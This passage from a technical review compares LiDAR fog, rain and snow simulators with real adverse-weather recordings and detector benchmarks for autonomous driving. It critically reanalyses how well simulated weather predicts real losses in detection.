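| 40 m | 1.1% | 1.2% | moves to about 5 m | vanishes |
| 30 m | 0.25% | 1.5% | moves to about 5 m | vanishes |

The scanner's threshold determines whether the same fog produces a gap or a false point. Hahner and colleagues' procedure has no threshold, so it keeps or moves every point and never deletes one. It also multiplies the distance of each moved point by a random factor between ½ and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the car.

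The model explains a pattern in real recordings. In one foggy scene from STF, false points filled the open space on one side of the road but were absent on the other, where a nearby hill returned a stronger echo than the fog did.

Hahner and colleagues make two simplifications in their model that matter for testing. They assume every surface has the same reflectivity, and they calculate the pulse's strength from each point's recorded intensity. Both echoes then scale with that intensity, so it cancels when the software compares them. In the simulation, a black car and a white car at the same distance therefore lose their points in the same fog. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that car paint reflects anywhere from 4% to 80% of the light, so real fog should hide the black car first.

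Hahner and colleagues assumed a reflectivity of one millionth, far below that of any car, because it gave intensities similar to those in STF's foggy recordings. The balance between the two echoes is therefore partly fitted to real fog rather than predicted from physics.

### Three rain simulators and real rain

In *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained three detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset and tested them on clear scenes, simulated rain and real rainy scenes from the same dataset.

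The LISA simulator calculates the average weakening of the laser pulse from the rainfall rate and a standard distribution of drop sizes. It then places individual drops wider than 0.05 mm at random in each beam and calculates the echo from each. If a drop's echo is stronger than the object's, the point moves to the drop. If both echoes are too weak to detect, the point disappears. Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a small random error in its distance.

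Kilic and colleagues compared LISA with two earlier methods. One was the fog model of Bijelic and colleagues, which they adapted by giving it the extinction coefficient of rain. The other was a rain model by Goodin and colleagues. The table shows how many points of mAP each detector lost for vehicles, with each simulated loss also given as a multiple of the real one:

| Detector and level | Clear score | Loss in real rain | Adapted fog model | LISA | Goodin's model |
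|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, level 1 | 58.4 | 18.4 | 7.6 (0.4×) | 29.5 (1.6×) | 47.8 (2.6×) |
| Part-A², level 1 | 64.1 | 15.6 | 5.3 (0.3×) | 32.3 (2.1×) | 52.2 (3.3×) |
| PV-RCNN, level 1 | 63.9 | 21.7 | 6.5 (0.3×) | 28.5 (1.3×) | 52.1 (2.4×) |
| SECOND, level 2 | 51.5 | 12.1 | 7.5 (0.6×) | 26.7 (2.2×) | 42.3 (3.5×) |
| Part-A², level 2 | 55.8 | 7.8 | 4.9 (0.6×) | 28.5 (3.7×) | 45.4 (5.8×) |
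| PV-RCNN, level 2 | 55.6 | 13.8 | 5.9 (0.4×) | 24.9 (1.8×) | 45.3 (3.3×) |

Level 1 covers vehicles with more than five LiDAR points, and level 2 adds harder ones with as few as one.

In every row, the adapted fog model under-predicted the loss, and LISA and Goodin's model over-predicted it. Kilic and colleagues argue on physical grounds that LISA is the most accurate of the three. But the fog model's predicted loss was closer in points to the real loss in five of the six rows, only barely so for SECOND at level 1.

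LISA's simulated rain also failed to predict which detector real rain affects most. At level 1, PV-RCNN lost the most in real rain and Part-A² the least, but in LISA's rain the order was reversed. Part-A² performed best both on clear scenes and in real rain, whereas PV-RCNN performed best in LISA's rain. With only three detectors, this mismatch could easily be chance.

### How hard it rained

Kilic and colleagues drew a rainfall rate for each simulated scene from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05. If this is the rate parameter, the average is 20 mm/h, with about 60% of scenes above 10 mm/h and 8% above 50 mm/h. They did not match these rates to the Waymo recordings, whose rainfall they do not report. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* reports that rain exceeds 10 mm/h in Germany only about 30 times a year, mostly for a few minutes. If the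 Waymo rain was ordinary, the simulated rain was much too heavy, and LISA might over-predict less at the right rate.

All three simulators used rainfall rates from the same distribution, but they predicted losses of 5, 32 and 52 points for Part-A² at level 1. A wrong rainfall rate therefore can't explain the differences between them. At most one of these predictions can be right for a given mixture of rain.

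The rainy scenes also seem to contain a different mix of vehicles. Including the harder vehicles of level 2 lowers the scores by 12–14% in clear weather and in all three kinds of simulated rain, but by only about 1% in real rain, so very few of the labelled vehicles in the rainy scenes can have been hard ones. Perhaps the streets were different, or perhaps rain removed so many points from distant cars that annotators never labelled them. Either way, level 2 compares harder vehicles in clear weather with easier ones in rain, which makes the loss from real rain look too small. The level 1 figures are probably a fairer test of the simulators, though the streets still differ.

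LISA's own detection threshold may be another source of over-prediction. The software treats the recorded intensity as the surface's reflectivity ρ, and an object's echo is too weak to detect if

ρ·exp(−2·β·R)/R² < 0.9/R_max²,

where R_max is the LiDAR's maximum range. For KITTI, Kilic and colleagues set R_max to 120 m. With no rain at all, β is 0, and the rule then rejects any surface with a reflectivity of 10% beyond 40 m, even though the real scanner recorded it. Rain of 20 mm/h has an extinction coefficient of about 0.0023 per metre, which only shortens the limit to 37 m. For surfaces like this, most of the deleted points would have nothing to do with rain.

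A run at 0 mm/h would show how much of the loss comes from this rule, but Kilic and colleagues don't report one. They conclude that missing points cause more missed vehicles than false points do, so an error in the threshold could matter a great deal.

The fog model's predictions also varied by dataset. On KITTI, simulated rain lowered PV-RCNN's score for cars of medium difficulty by 0.2 points, from 79.4 to 79.2, compared with a drop of 6.5 points on Waymo. The rainfall rates came from the same distribution, but the model depends on recorded intensities, which different scanners record on different scales.

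LISA did better when used for retraining, and detectors trained on its rain gained between 2.3 and 5.7 points in real rain at level 1. But Goodin's model produced the best training rain for PV-RCNN, raising its score by 4.5 points, even though the model had over-predicted that detector's loss by a factor of 2.4. Training on the same rain lowered Part-A²'s score by 14 points.

Kilic and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would need scans of the same objects in the same places, in clear weather and in real rain, but they knew of no public dataset with such scans.

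### Training on simulated fog

Hahner and colleagues worked with real fog from STF. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scenes, then trained each again with simulated fog added at random, at MORs from about 600 m down to 50 m. They also repeated the training with the fog model of Bijelic and colleagues. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, with a box counting as correct at an overlap of 0.5. The first three columns of scores come from training without fog:

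| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, trained with Bijelic's fog | Dense fog, trained with Hahner's fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

Training with Hahner and colleagues' simulated fog improved all five detectors' car detection in dense fog by 1.0 to 4.6 points. In light fog, it helped three detectors and slightly hurt two. The gains in dense fog are small compared with the 31 to 39 points that the detectors lost between clear weather and dense fog.

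The gains also depend on how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. When Hahner and colleagues raised the required overlap for cars to 0.7 in their supplementary results, the gains in dense fog shrank to between 0.2 and 2.8 points, and SECOND and PointPillars did better when trained on Bijelic's simulated fog than on Hahner's.

These scores don't show whether simulated fog predicts real losses, because Hahner and colleagues don't report how any detector performed on simulated fog. They had what they needed to test this, including 1,847 clear test scenes from the same sensor. They could have added fog to those scenes, run the clear-trained detectors on them, and compared the predicted loss with the real one. The test would be demanding, because a good simulator would have to reproduce both the average loss and the growth in the gap between the best and worst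 detectors, from about 3 points in clear weather to 11 in dense fog.

The fog would still not be matched for severity, because STF's dense fog covers every visibility (MOR) below 100 m. The echo from an object 30 m away falls to 17% of its clear-weather strength at a MOR of 100 m and to 0.25% at a MOR of 30 m.

The real loss is also uncertain, because STF's foggy scenes seem to be easier than its clear ones. Bijelic and colleagues trained a separate detector for each sensor on clear scenes. For cars of moderate difficulty, the LiDAR detector fell from 57.3 in clear weather to 25.2 in dense fog, but the camera detector rose from 75.8 to 78.3 and the radar detector from 8.5 to 13.6. Fog doesn't help a camera, so the camera's gain probably comes from differences between the scenes. Bijelic and colleagues suggest that the bad-weather scenes may contain fewer vehicles, or vehicles farther apart,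 so fewer are partly hidden. If so, dense fog would lower LiDAR detection by more than 32 points on comparable scenes, and a simulator that matched the 32-point drop would be too mild.

Hahner and colleagues also tried a filter that keeps only points present in both the strongest and the last echo of a pulse. A solid object should produce both, so any point the filter removes must be noise. The filter raised the scores for cars in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It can't remove fog points that are both the strongest and the last echo, but the small gain supports Kilic and colleagues' view that missing points do more harm than false ones.

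### A simpler model from a 30 m chamber

The fog model that both teams used for comparison comes from the supplement to STF. Bijelic and colleagues start with the greatest distance at which the scanner can still detect a surface,

d_max = ln((I + g)/n)/(2·β),

where I is the point's intensity in clear air, from 0 to 1. The constants g and n stand for the scanner's gain and noise, and Bijelic and colleagues set them with the help of measurements in the fog chamber. For one Velodyne scanner they are 0.35 and 0.05. A point beyond d_max may vanish, move to a random distance or move to the distance at which the fog has halved the beam. Slow waves in the fog density make the point cloud wobble, as it does in real drifting fog.

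In fog with a MOR of 50 m, d_max is 27.5 m for the brightest possible surface. The point 30 m away is therefore always lost or moved, whereas Hahner and colleagues' settings keep it. For a surface that reflects nothing, d_max is still 16 m. Kilic and colleagues object to this because a real gain multiplies the signal and can't produce one where none exists.

The simpler model is the better supported of the two at close range in thick fog, because its measurements come from those conditions. Bijelic and colleagues validated it only for visibilities up to 50 m. Hahner and colleagues report that its false points become apparent only when the MOR falls below 25 m, which doesn't match real recordings.

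Two studies that trained detectors with this model got different results. Training with it improved car detection in dense fog for all five detectors that Hahner and colleagues tested, and changed their clear-weather scores by at most about 1.4 points. But Bijelic and colleagues' own LiDAR detector gained only 0.8 points in dense fog, and lost 9.3 in light fog and 7.4 in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues think the detector learned that objects can exist where there are no points, and so began to report objects that weren't there.

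### Four scanners in the fog chamber

The chamber measurements show several effects that neither fog model includes. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, by members of the same team, tested two Velodyne and two Ibeo scanners in Cerema's chamber, using mannequins, a car and flat targets that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light. A person moved the targets away from the scanner until the last point on them disappeared. With visibility below 40 m, all four scanners lost even the 90% target at well under 25 m.

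Under the assumptions used for the table of echoes, Hahner and colleagues' settings keep every point within about 30 m when the MOR is 40 m. They therefore seem to delete or move too few points for scanners like these. The chamber limit itself probably overstates the scanners' range, because the targets faced the scanner and got wet, and their shiny surfaces returned more light than dry ones would have.

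The Velodyne scanners adjust their own laser power, raising it when a pulse returns no clear echo. In fog, though, the power setting averaged only 5 out of a maximum of 7. The team suspects that the scanners picked up strong echoes from nearby droplets and therefore left the power too low to reach the objects behind them. Raising the power manually extended the range. A simulator with fixed laser power would not reproduce this failure, and a change to the scanner's software could remove it in the same fog.

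One Velodyne model produced a constant ring of false points around itself because it reported a point at a default distance even when an echo was below the noise level. A detector's training or test data would not include this ring if it contained only droplet echoes.

The recorded intensities were also a poor measure of reflectivity. Targets that reflect 5% of the light had intensities only about 20% lower than targets that reflect 90%, although they send back one-eighteenth as much light. LISA treats intensity as reflectivity, so for a scanner like this it would make dark objects far too easy to detect. This error has the opposite effect to the one in LISA's threshold, and which is larger may depend on the scanner.

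### Measured fog and rain outdoors

In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2022), Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues set up three stationary scanners on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, for six months, next to instruments that measured visibility and rainfall. The scene in front of the scanners stayed the same, so changes in the point cloud came mostly from the weather.

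The three scanners responded very differently to the same air:

| Scanner | False points in fog | Typical distance of false points in fog | False points in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP16 | almost none | – | up to about 0.0015 per beam |
| Ouster OS1 | below 800 m visibility | 0.2–0.5 m | similar to the Velodyne |
| Blickfeld Cube 1 | below 2,500 m visibility | 3–10 m | over 0.2 per beam at 59 mm/h |

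The figures for rain are medians. At its worst, the Blickfeld scanner gave more than 100 times as many false points per beam as the Velodyne. Hahner and colleagues' settings put false points at about 5 m. That distance would suit the Blickfeld scanner but not the Ouster, and it would be entirely wrong for this Velodyne. A developer can't use a simulator fitted to one scanner to predict the failures of another.

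Thin fog had more effect than the two-way formula suggests. At a visibility of around 2,000 m, the scanners began to lose targets 50 to 66 m away that reflect 50% of the light, though by the formula 82–86% of the echo should remain. The targets were probably close to the limit of the scanners' range, so a small loss was enough to hide them. A simulator needs data on how far each point's signal was above the detection threshold, and a point cloud recorded in clear weather doesn't contain that information.

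Rainfall also changed too quickly for a single label to describe a whole recording. In one recording it rose from 4 mm/h to over 10 mm/h and fell back within 20 seconds, and the number of false points rose and fell with it. Matching simulated to real rain by severity in LiDAR tests therefore requires measuring rainfall every few seconds.

Linnhoff and colleagues criticise artificial weather because chambers tend to use extreme fog, their walls always return an echo, and spray nozzles can leave visible pillars of rain. Their recordings would let researchers add simulated fog at the measured visibility to a clear scan and compare it with the real foggy scan of the same targets, which the chambers can't do. Because the scene has no traffic, this would test the point cloud but not a detector's misses.

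### Closer models of the scanner

Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023) compared simulated and measured echoes directly in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance*. They built a virtual Blickfeld Cube 1, including its light detector, electronics and echo detection method, and tested it against the real scanner in a large Japanese rain hall and the Ingolstadt fog hall. The results agreed well, provided the simulated rain had the same drop sizes as the rain in the hall. Matching the rainfall rate alone may therefore not be enough, and the standard drop-size distribution used in LISA could be wrong for a sprinkler.

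Their model, unlike the simpler ones, also covers cases where light scattered back by droplets raises the background level in the detector without producing a false point. The higher background can hide the echo of a dark object close to the sensor. Software that works on finished point clouds can't reproduce this effect, because they keep only selected echoes and not the rest of the signal.

Droplet size can matter in fog too. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* found only one published formula relating fog backscatter to visibility, the one Hahner and colleagues use, and none for rain. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaced this kind of formula with a calculation based on droplet sizes. Detection scores changed clearly in strong fog but little in moderate fog, and the formula made detection look easier than the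 calculation did. Both sets of scores came from simulated fog, so they show how sensitive the results are to droplet size but not which method is right.

*A simple experimental method to estimate and benchmark automotive LIDARs performance* (Cassanelli, Cattini and colleagues, 2024) describes a much cheaper physical test, in which a 1 m box of fog stands between the scanner and the targets. Very thick fog in the box can weaken an echo as much as thinner fog spread along a road. But it can't produce false points at the distances where road fog would, because all the droplets are within the same metre.

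A scanner's signal processing can change the result as much as the fog does. Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, trained a neural network to process the full record of returning light instead of picking out peaks. This extended the range in fog by up to 17 m, more than half the length of the chamber in which Bijelic and colleagues calibrated their model.

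*Fog-FWL* provides 7,527 such full records from real scenes, with one to three vehicles 10–20 m away behind patches of machine-made fog. The team sorted the recordings by how much of the vehicles' clear-air echo remained:

| Share of clear-air echo remaining | Vehicle is the strongest echo | Vehicle is among the three strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 40–70% | 26% of rays | 66% of rays |
| Below 40% | 12% of rays | 35% of rays |

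Under Hahner and colleagues' settings, an object 30 m away still returns the strongest echo when only 2.7% of that echo's clear-air strength is left. In these recordings, a vehicle's echo usually stopped being the strongest while more than 40% was left. These figures don't transfer directly to an ordinary scanner, because the sensor is an experimental single-photon counter and dense fog patches just in front of a car are harsher than even fog. But they suggest that a simulator with uniform fog could leave far too many points on a vehicle behind a fog bank, so a detector tested on its output would miss fewer vehicles than it would in such conditions on the road.

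## Simulated snowfall against real winter driving

A single snowflake close to a LiDAR can block much of a laser pulse, so a snow simulator has to place flakes one by one. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, built a simulator that calculates how much of each pulse every flake blocks. Like their earlier fog model, it starts from a scan recorded in clear weather and estimates what the scanner would have measured in snow.

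### One pulse among the flakes

The software treats each scan line as a flat disc around the sensor and scatters flakes across it at random. The snowfall rate, from 0 to 2.5 mm/h, determines the number and sizes of the flakes. Each flake is an opaque ball that reflects 90% of the light hitting it. The beam widens by about 3 mm per metre, so a 3 mm flake blocks a fifth of the beam at 5 m and a tenth at 10 m. The rest of the light continues to the car being scanned.

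An echo's strength is proportional to ρ·s/R², where ρ is the reflectivity of the flake or car, s the share of the beam that hits it and R its distance. The software adds up overlapping echoes and keeps the highest peak as the reported point. The table applies this to a car 30 m away that reflects 50% of the light, with one 3 mm flake in the beam. Echo strengths are multiples of the car's echo in clear air:

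| Distance to flake | Share of beam blocked | Flake's echo | Car's echo | Reported point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20% | 13 | 0.80 | flake |
| 10 m | 10% | 1.6 | 0.90 | flake |
| 15 m | 7% | 0.48 | 0.93 | car |
| 20 m | 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | car |

A flake of this size replaces the car in the scan only if it is within about 12 m of the scanner. Real recordings fit this fairly well. Farhani, Rahman and colleagues drove through heavy snow in Canada and found most of the false points within 10 m of the scanner (*3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions*, 2025).

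The flat disc is a simplification that makes each simulated flake block too much light. A real flake a tenth as wide as a round beam would cover only about 1% of the beam's cross-section. Whether the snow as a whole blocks too much light depends on how many flakes the software puts in each disc.

In snowfall, the air between the flakes stays clear, so a lidar pulse that hits no flake returns at full strength. But LISA, which can simulate snow as well as rain, weakens every point according to its distance.

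Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet ground, which they found to be the main cause of missing road points in STF's bad-weather recordings. A film of water reflects part of the pulse away from the scanner. The software calculates the strength of the remaining echo from the depth of the water and deletes the point if the echo falls below the scanner's noise level.

### Seven detectors in real snow

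To test the simulator, Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on STF's clear scenes, then trained them again with simulated snow in every tenth scene. They did the same with LISA's snow and with their own fog model. The test scenes contained real snow, 2,512 of them light and 1,404 heavy. The scores are average precision for cars of moderate difficulty up to 80 m away, averaged over three training runs:

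| Detector | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow | Heavy, trained with fog | Heavy, trained with LISA | Heavy, trained with Hahner's snow and wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
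| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 31.4 |

The clear, light-snow and first heavy-snow columns show results from training without simulated weather. Those detectors scored 5 to 7 points lower in heavy snow than in clear weather. Training with the full simulation recovered 0.5 to 2.1 points and outperformed the two competing methods for every detector. In light snow, it improved six detectors slightly but lowered SECOND's score by 0.7 points. It is doubtful that simulating wet ground helps with detecting cars, because four of the seven detectors did better in heavy snow when trained with simulated flakes alone.

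As with fog, Hahner and colleagues did not take a detector trained on clear weather and test it in simulated weather, so the table does not show whether the simulator would have predicted the real loss of 5 to 7 points.

Matching the severity would also be difficult. Hahner and colleagues sorted the real scenes by how many points a snow filter would remove from a box 10 m long in front of the car. They counted 10 to 79 points as light snow and 80 or more as heavy snow. A point count can't be converted to millimetres per hour without knowing the properties of the flakes and the scanner. Snowfall rates are also hard to compare between studies. Farhani and colleagues put their heaviest day at about 35 mm/h, which is 14 times the highest rate in Hahner's range, but one figure may refer to the depth of fresh snow and the other to the water it would melt into.

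Farhani and colleagues say the literature lacks a direct comparison of simulated and real snow, but their own attempt doesn't really supply one. They adjusted the number of flakes in their simulator to match two real snowy days and copied the positions of the false points from one of those days, so the resemblance near the sensor is partly a result of this fitting. They acknowledge that their clear and snowy recordings come from different scenes. They also describe a segmentation model's mistakes on a simulated scene but give no score for real snow.

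### Better detection in heavier snow

In such a simulator, a flake can weaken, move or remove a point on a car, but it hardly ever adds one, so a detector should do steadily worse as the snow gets heavier. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found the opposite in two sets of real recordings.

Their own dataset, WADS-3D, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowfall can be extreme. It has 4,100 labelled frames with 30,104 cars, recorded with a 64-channel scanner, which sweeps 64 laser lines around the vehicle. The other dataset, CADC, was recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, with a 32-channel scanner. According to *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), it covers 75 drives and just over 20 km on three days in March 2018 and February 2019.

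Yang and Bos ran five detectors on WADS-3D and CADC. For WADS-3D, they used detectors trained on clear KITTI scans, since KITTI's scanner also has 64 channels. For CADC, they retrained the detectors on half of the frames, with the falling snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

The researchers measured snowfall by counting the points that two filters identified as flakes. The counts ranged from 764 to 19,386 per frame in WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 in CADC. They then sorted the frames into bins of increasing snowfall, each with about the same number of cars. Average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors on WADS-3D. On CADC it varied more from bin to bin but also tended to rise.

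The increase came from finding more of the cars as the snow got heavier. False detections fluctuated, but not enough to cancel the gain.

Falling snow still did some harm. When Yang and Bos removed the flakes from the WADS-3D frames, average precision rose by a mean of 6.72%, but the upward trend with snowfall remained. On CADC, filtering made almost no difference. In Hahner and colleagues' tests on STF, filtering lowered all seven detectors' scores in heavy snow by 0.3 to 1.5 points because it also removed real points. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All Weather Autonomy* reports that filtering helped 3D detection in bad weather, but that the filters needed tuning to the scanner and the weather. The gain from filtering is therefore a poor measure of the harm the flakes do.

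Hahner and colleagues found a steady decline in detection on real snow, although Yang and Bos cite their paper as an example of simulation studies that report one. All seven detectors trained on clear weather scored lower in light snow than in clear weather, and lower again in heavy snow. Detection therefore falls as real snowfall increases in STF, but rises in WADS-3D and CADC. Neither trend shows the effect of snow alone, because nobody recorded the same traffic at each level of snowfall.

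### What changed along with the snow

Yang and Bos looked for the cause by classing each labelled car as found or missed. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the outcome from properties of the car and the scene. These included the number of LiDAR points on the car, its distance, size and brightness, the traffic density, and the snowfall. They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each property contributed to the predictions.

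On WADS-3D, the point count and distance together received 40–50% of the credit. On CADC, the point count alone received about 55% and point brightness 18%. Snowfall received less than 3% on WADS-3D and a negligible share on CADC.

The number of points on an average car also rose with snowfall:

| Dataset | Property | Correlation with snowfall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADS-3D | Points per car | 0.820 | 0.004 |
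| WADS-3D | Distance to car | −0.282 | 0.43 |
| CADC | Points per car | 0.733 | 0.002 |
| CADC | Brightness of points | 0.694 | 0.004 |

Yang and Bos conclude that cars in the snowiest frames were easier to find because they had more points. That seems right as a description of the recordings, but it is much less certain why the cars had more points.

The p-values are consistent with 10 snowfall bins for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC, so each correlation rests on very few bin averages. The standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation between snowfall and distance runs from −0.77 to 0.42, so the cars in heavy snow could well have been closer. The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance, so a car 15% closer has about 38% more points.

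Snowfall readings may also be higher in easier scenes. Yang and Bos measured snowfall by counting snow points from the same scanner whose detections they were judging. A pulse can pass more flakes on an open road than in a narrow street, where a wall stops it early. The same snowfall could therefore produce more snow points on an open road, where cars are also easier to detect because fewer are hidden behind others.

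Missing labels could produce the same pattern, and may also be a problem in the Waymo rain recordings. If annotators leave out distant cars that heavy snow has almost hidden, the average number of points per labelled car rises and the detector appears to improve. Yang and Bos do not test for this.

An invented example shows how much the mix of traffic can matter. Two towns each record 100 cars in clear weather and 100 in heavy snow:

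| Recordings | Near cars found | Far cars found | Number of near and far cars | All cars found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, clear | 90% | 50% | 40 near, 60 far | 66% |
| Town A, heavy snow | 80% | 40% | 80 near, 20 far | 72% |
| Town B, clear | 90% | 50% | 80 near, 20 far | 82% |
| Town B, heavy snow | 90% | 50% | 40 near, 60 far | 66% |

In Town A, snow lowers the detector's score by 10 points at either distance, but its overall score rises by 6 because traffic has bunched up near the camera car. In Town B, snow doesn't lower the score at either distance, but the overall score falls by 16 because most of the cars are now farther away. Comparing cars at the same distance shows the effect of snow correctly in both towns.

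The same correction is misleading for point counts. Falling snow doesn't change how far away a car is, but it removes points from it. Suppose snow reduces a car from 100 points to 60, and a tester compares it with a car that had 60 points in clear weather. If the detector treats the two alike, the comparison will show no effect of snow, even though snow removed 40% of the points. The small effect attributed to snowfall in Yang and Bos's analysis is therefore weak evidence that falling snow is harmless, because the point count already accounts for much of the harm.

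### Snow on cars, roads and sensors

Yang and Bos suspect that the extra points come from snow lying on the cars. Car paint is shiny, so a pulse that strikes a door or bonnet at a shallow angle can bounce away from the sensor. Snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. A layer of snow also makes the car bigger.

*Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), a companion experiment, tested this explanation by scanning snow-covered and clean vehicles with four LiDARs. The snow-covered vehicles returned more points and stronger echoes. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but not that it is large enough to explain the trend on the road. The added size alone probably isn't enough, because 15 cm of snow on the roof of a car 1.5 m high adds about 10% to its outline from behind. The change in reflection could contribute much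 more, especially for distant cars that barely return an echo when clean.

Yang and Bos offer two other possible explanations. Snow might smooth hedges and rough road edges, making cars stand out better. Flakes falling close to a car might also end up inside its bounding box and fill out its shape. The trend remained after they filtered out the flakes, which is somewhat at odds with the second explanation, but a filter could miss flakes very close to the bodywork.

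Hahner's simulator and LISA leave out lying snow. If lying snow makes cars easier to detect, as Yang and Bos think, both simulators would predict too many misses of snow-covered cars. They could also predict too few, because a ploughed bank at the roadside can hide the lower half of a parked car and neither simulator models such banks. Lying snow may do little to make pedestrians easier to detect, because they shake it off as they move. Yang and Bos studied only cars and leave pedestrians to future work.

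Snow can also settle on the scanner itself. *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) describes tests in a Canadian chamber about 21 m long, with a snow gun and an automotive LiDAR behind a plexiglass window. The team compared the number of points on the same target in snow and when dry. With the scene fixed, heavier snowfall made the points disappear faster, as did tilting the sensor. But snow was both sticking to the window and filling the air, so the tests don't show how much of the loss a simulator of airborne snow should reproduce. Wet snow near freezing point sticks best, so temperature is another condition to match.

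### The same roads with and without snow

Published estimates of the total effect of real snow vary widely. In one discussed by Yang and Bos, Sun and colleagues reported that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%. Sun and colleagues had merged four datasets, including WADS and CADC, recorded with different scanners. A 32-channel scanner puts roughly half as many points on a car as a 64-channel one with the same field of view, so comparing those recordings could show a large loss even without snow.

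*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports a larger gap. Detectors trained on clear KITTI scans scored between 6.8 and 18.4 for cars in CADC's snow, depending on the detector and measure, while detectors trained on CADC scored between 47.9 and 56.9. The difference of about 40 points also includes the effects of moving from Germany to Canada and from a 64-channel lidar to a 32-channel one.

The best-controlled estimate comes from Tang, Sedwards and colleagues' *How Hard is Snow?* (2025). Their dataset, CADC+, pairs 74 of CADC's snowy drives with clear-weather drives by the same vehicle in the same period, some only a day apart. They could match 53 of the snowy drives closely by road. For the other 21, they chose similar places, such as a different car park, or similar traffic.

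They trained the detector VoxelNeXt on different versions of the data and tested it on real clear and snowy scenes. The scores are average precision for cars on the easier of two levels:

| Training data | Tested in snow | Tested in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Snow | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Snow, flakes removed by DROR | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Snow, flakes removed by LiSnowNet | 64.9 | 68.8 |

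The detector trained on clear weather lost 9.3 points in snow, or 13%. That is far below the 50% and 40-point figures, which suggests that differences in scanner and location caused much of those losses. Training on snow recovered 3.2 of the 9.3 points, so part of the loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with snow. When Tang and colleagues also trained the detector on automatically labelled frames, the loss shrank to 6.6 points.

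Tang and colleagues report that cars in the clear and snowy drives had almost the same distribution of point counts. This makes it less likely that distance or traffic caused the loss. It also seems to conflict with the idea that snow greatly increases the number of points on a car. Falling snow may have removed about as many points as lying snow added, or the clear drives, which took place in the same winter, may have included many snow-covered cars. In the second case, the 9.3-point loss would mostly measure the effect of falling snow and leave out much of the effect of lying snow.

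The CADC+ results are compatible with the trend that Yang and Bos found. Detection can be worse in snow than in clear weather and still improve from light to heavy snow, if the snowiest scenes happen to be easier. Yang and Bos had no clear-weather frames in either dataset, so they could only compare lighter snow with heavier snow. Their CADC detectors had also been trained on frames from the same snowy days, which included snow-covered cars.

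The last two rows of the table test the reverse of simulation, using DROR and LiSnowNet to remove falling flakes from snowy scans. Detectors trained on the cleaned scans scored 66.8 and 68.8 in clear weather, slightly below the detector trained on untreated snow. They should have scored close to 73.5 if flakes in the air were the only difference between snowy and clear scans. Settled snow could be part of the reason, but the filters also delete real points and can't restore those that the flakes hid.

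Adding Hahner and colleagues' simulated snow to the clear drives in CADC+ would show whether a simulator predicts the 9.3-point loss. Tang and colleagues omitted this test because the available simulators did not suit their scanner without careful fitting. A newer dataset from Finland offers more real snow but no clear drives for comparison, because the team recorded all of it in snowy conditions, according to Aksoy (2026) in *Release of Snowy Scenes*.

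### Rendered snow in camera images

In *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images* (2019), Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann describe a frequently cited simulator for camera images. It uses distances from a stereo camera to rebuild each street photograph as a 3D scene, then places snowflakes in the scene so that a parked car hides the flakes behind it and nearer flakes cover the car. The flakes are blurred by their movement during a 16.7 ms exposure, which depends on wind, gravity and the vehicle's own speed. The simulator adds fog using the scattering model, with a separate extinction coefficient for each of the three colours.

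For ordinary snow, a snowfall rate of R mm/h corresponds to 0.47·R grams of snow per cubic metre of air, and dividing by the mass of one flake gives the number of flakes. Von Bernuth and colleagues give that mass as 0.2 g, which must be a misprint or a serious error. A water drop 7 mm across has that mass, and at 1 mm/h there would be only about two such flakes in each cubic metre. With 0.2 mg there would be about 2,350, which fits much better with the billions of flakes they describe. Anyone using the formula as published would test in snow a thousand times too sparse.

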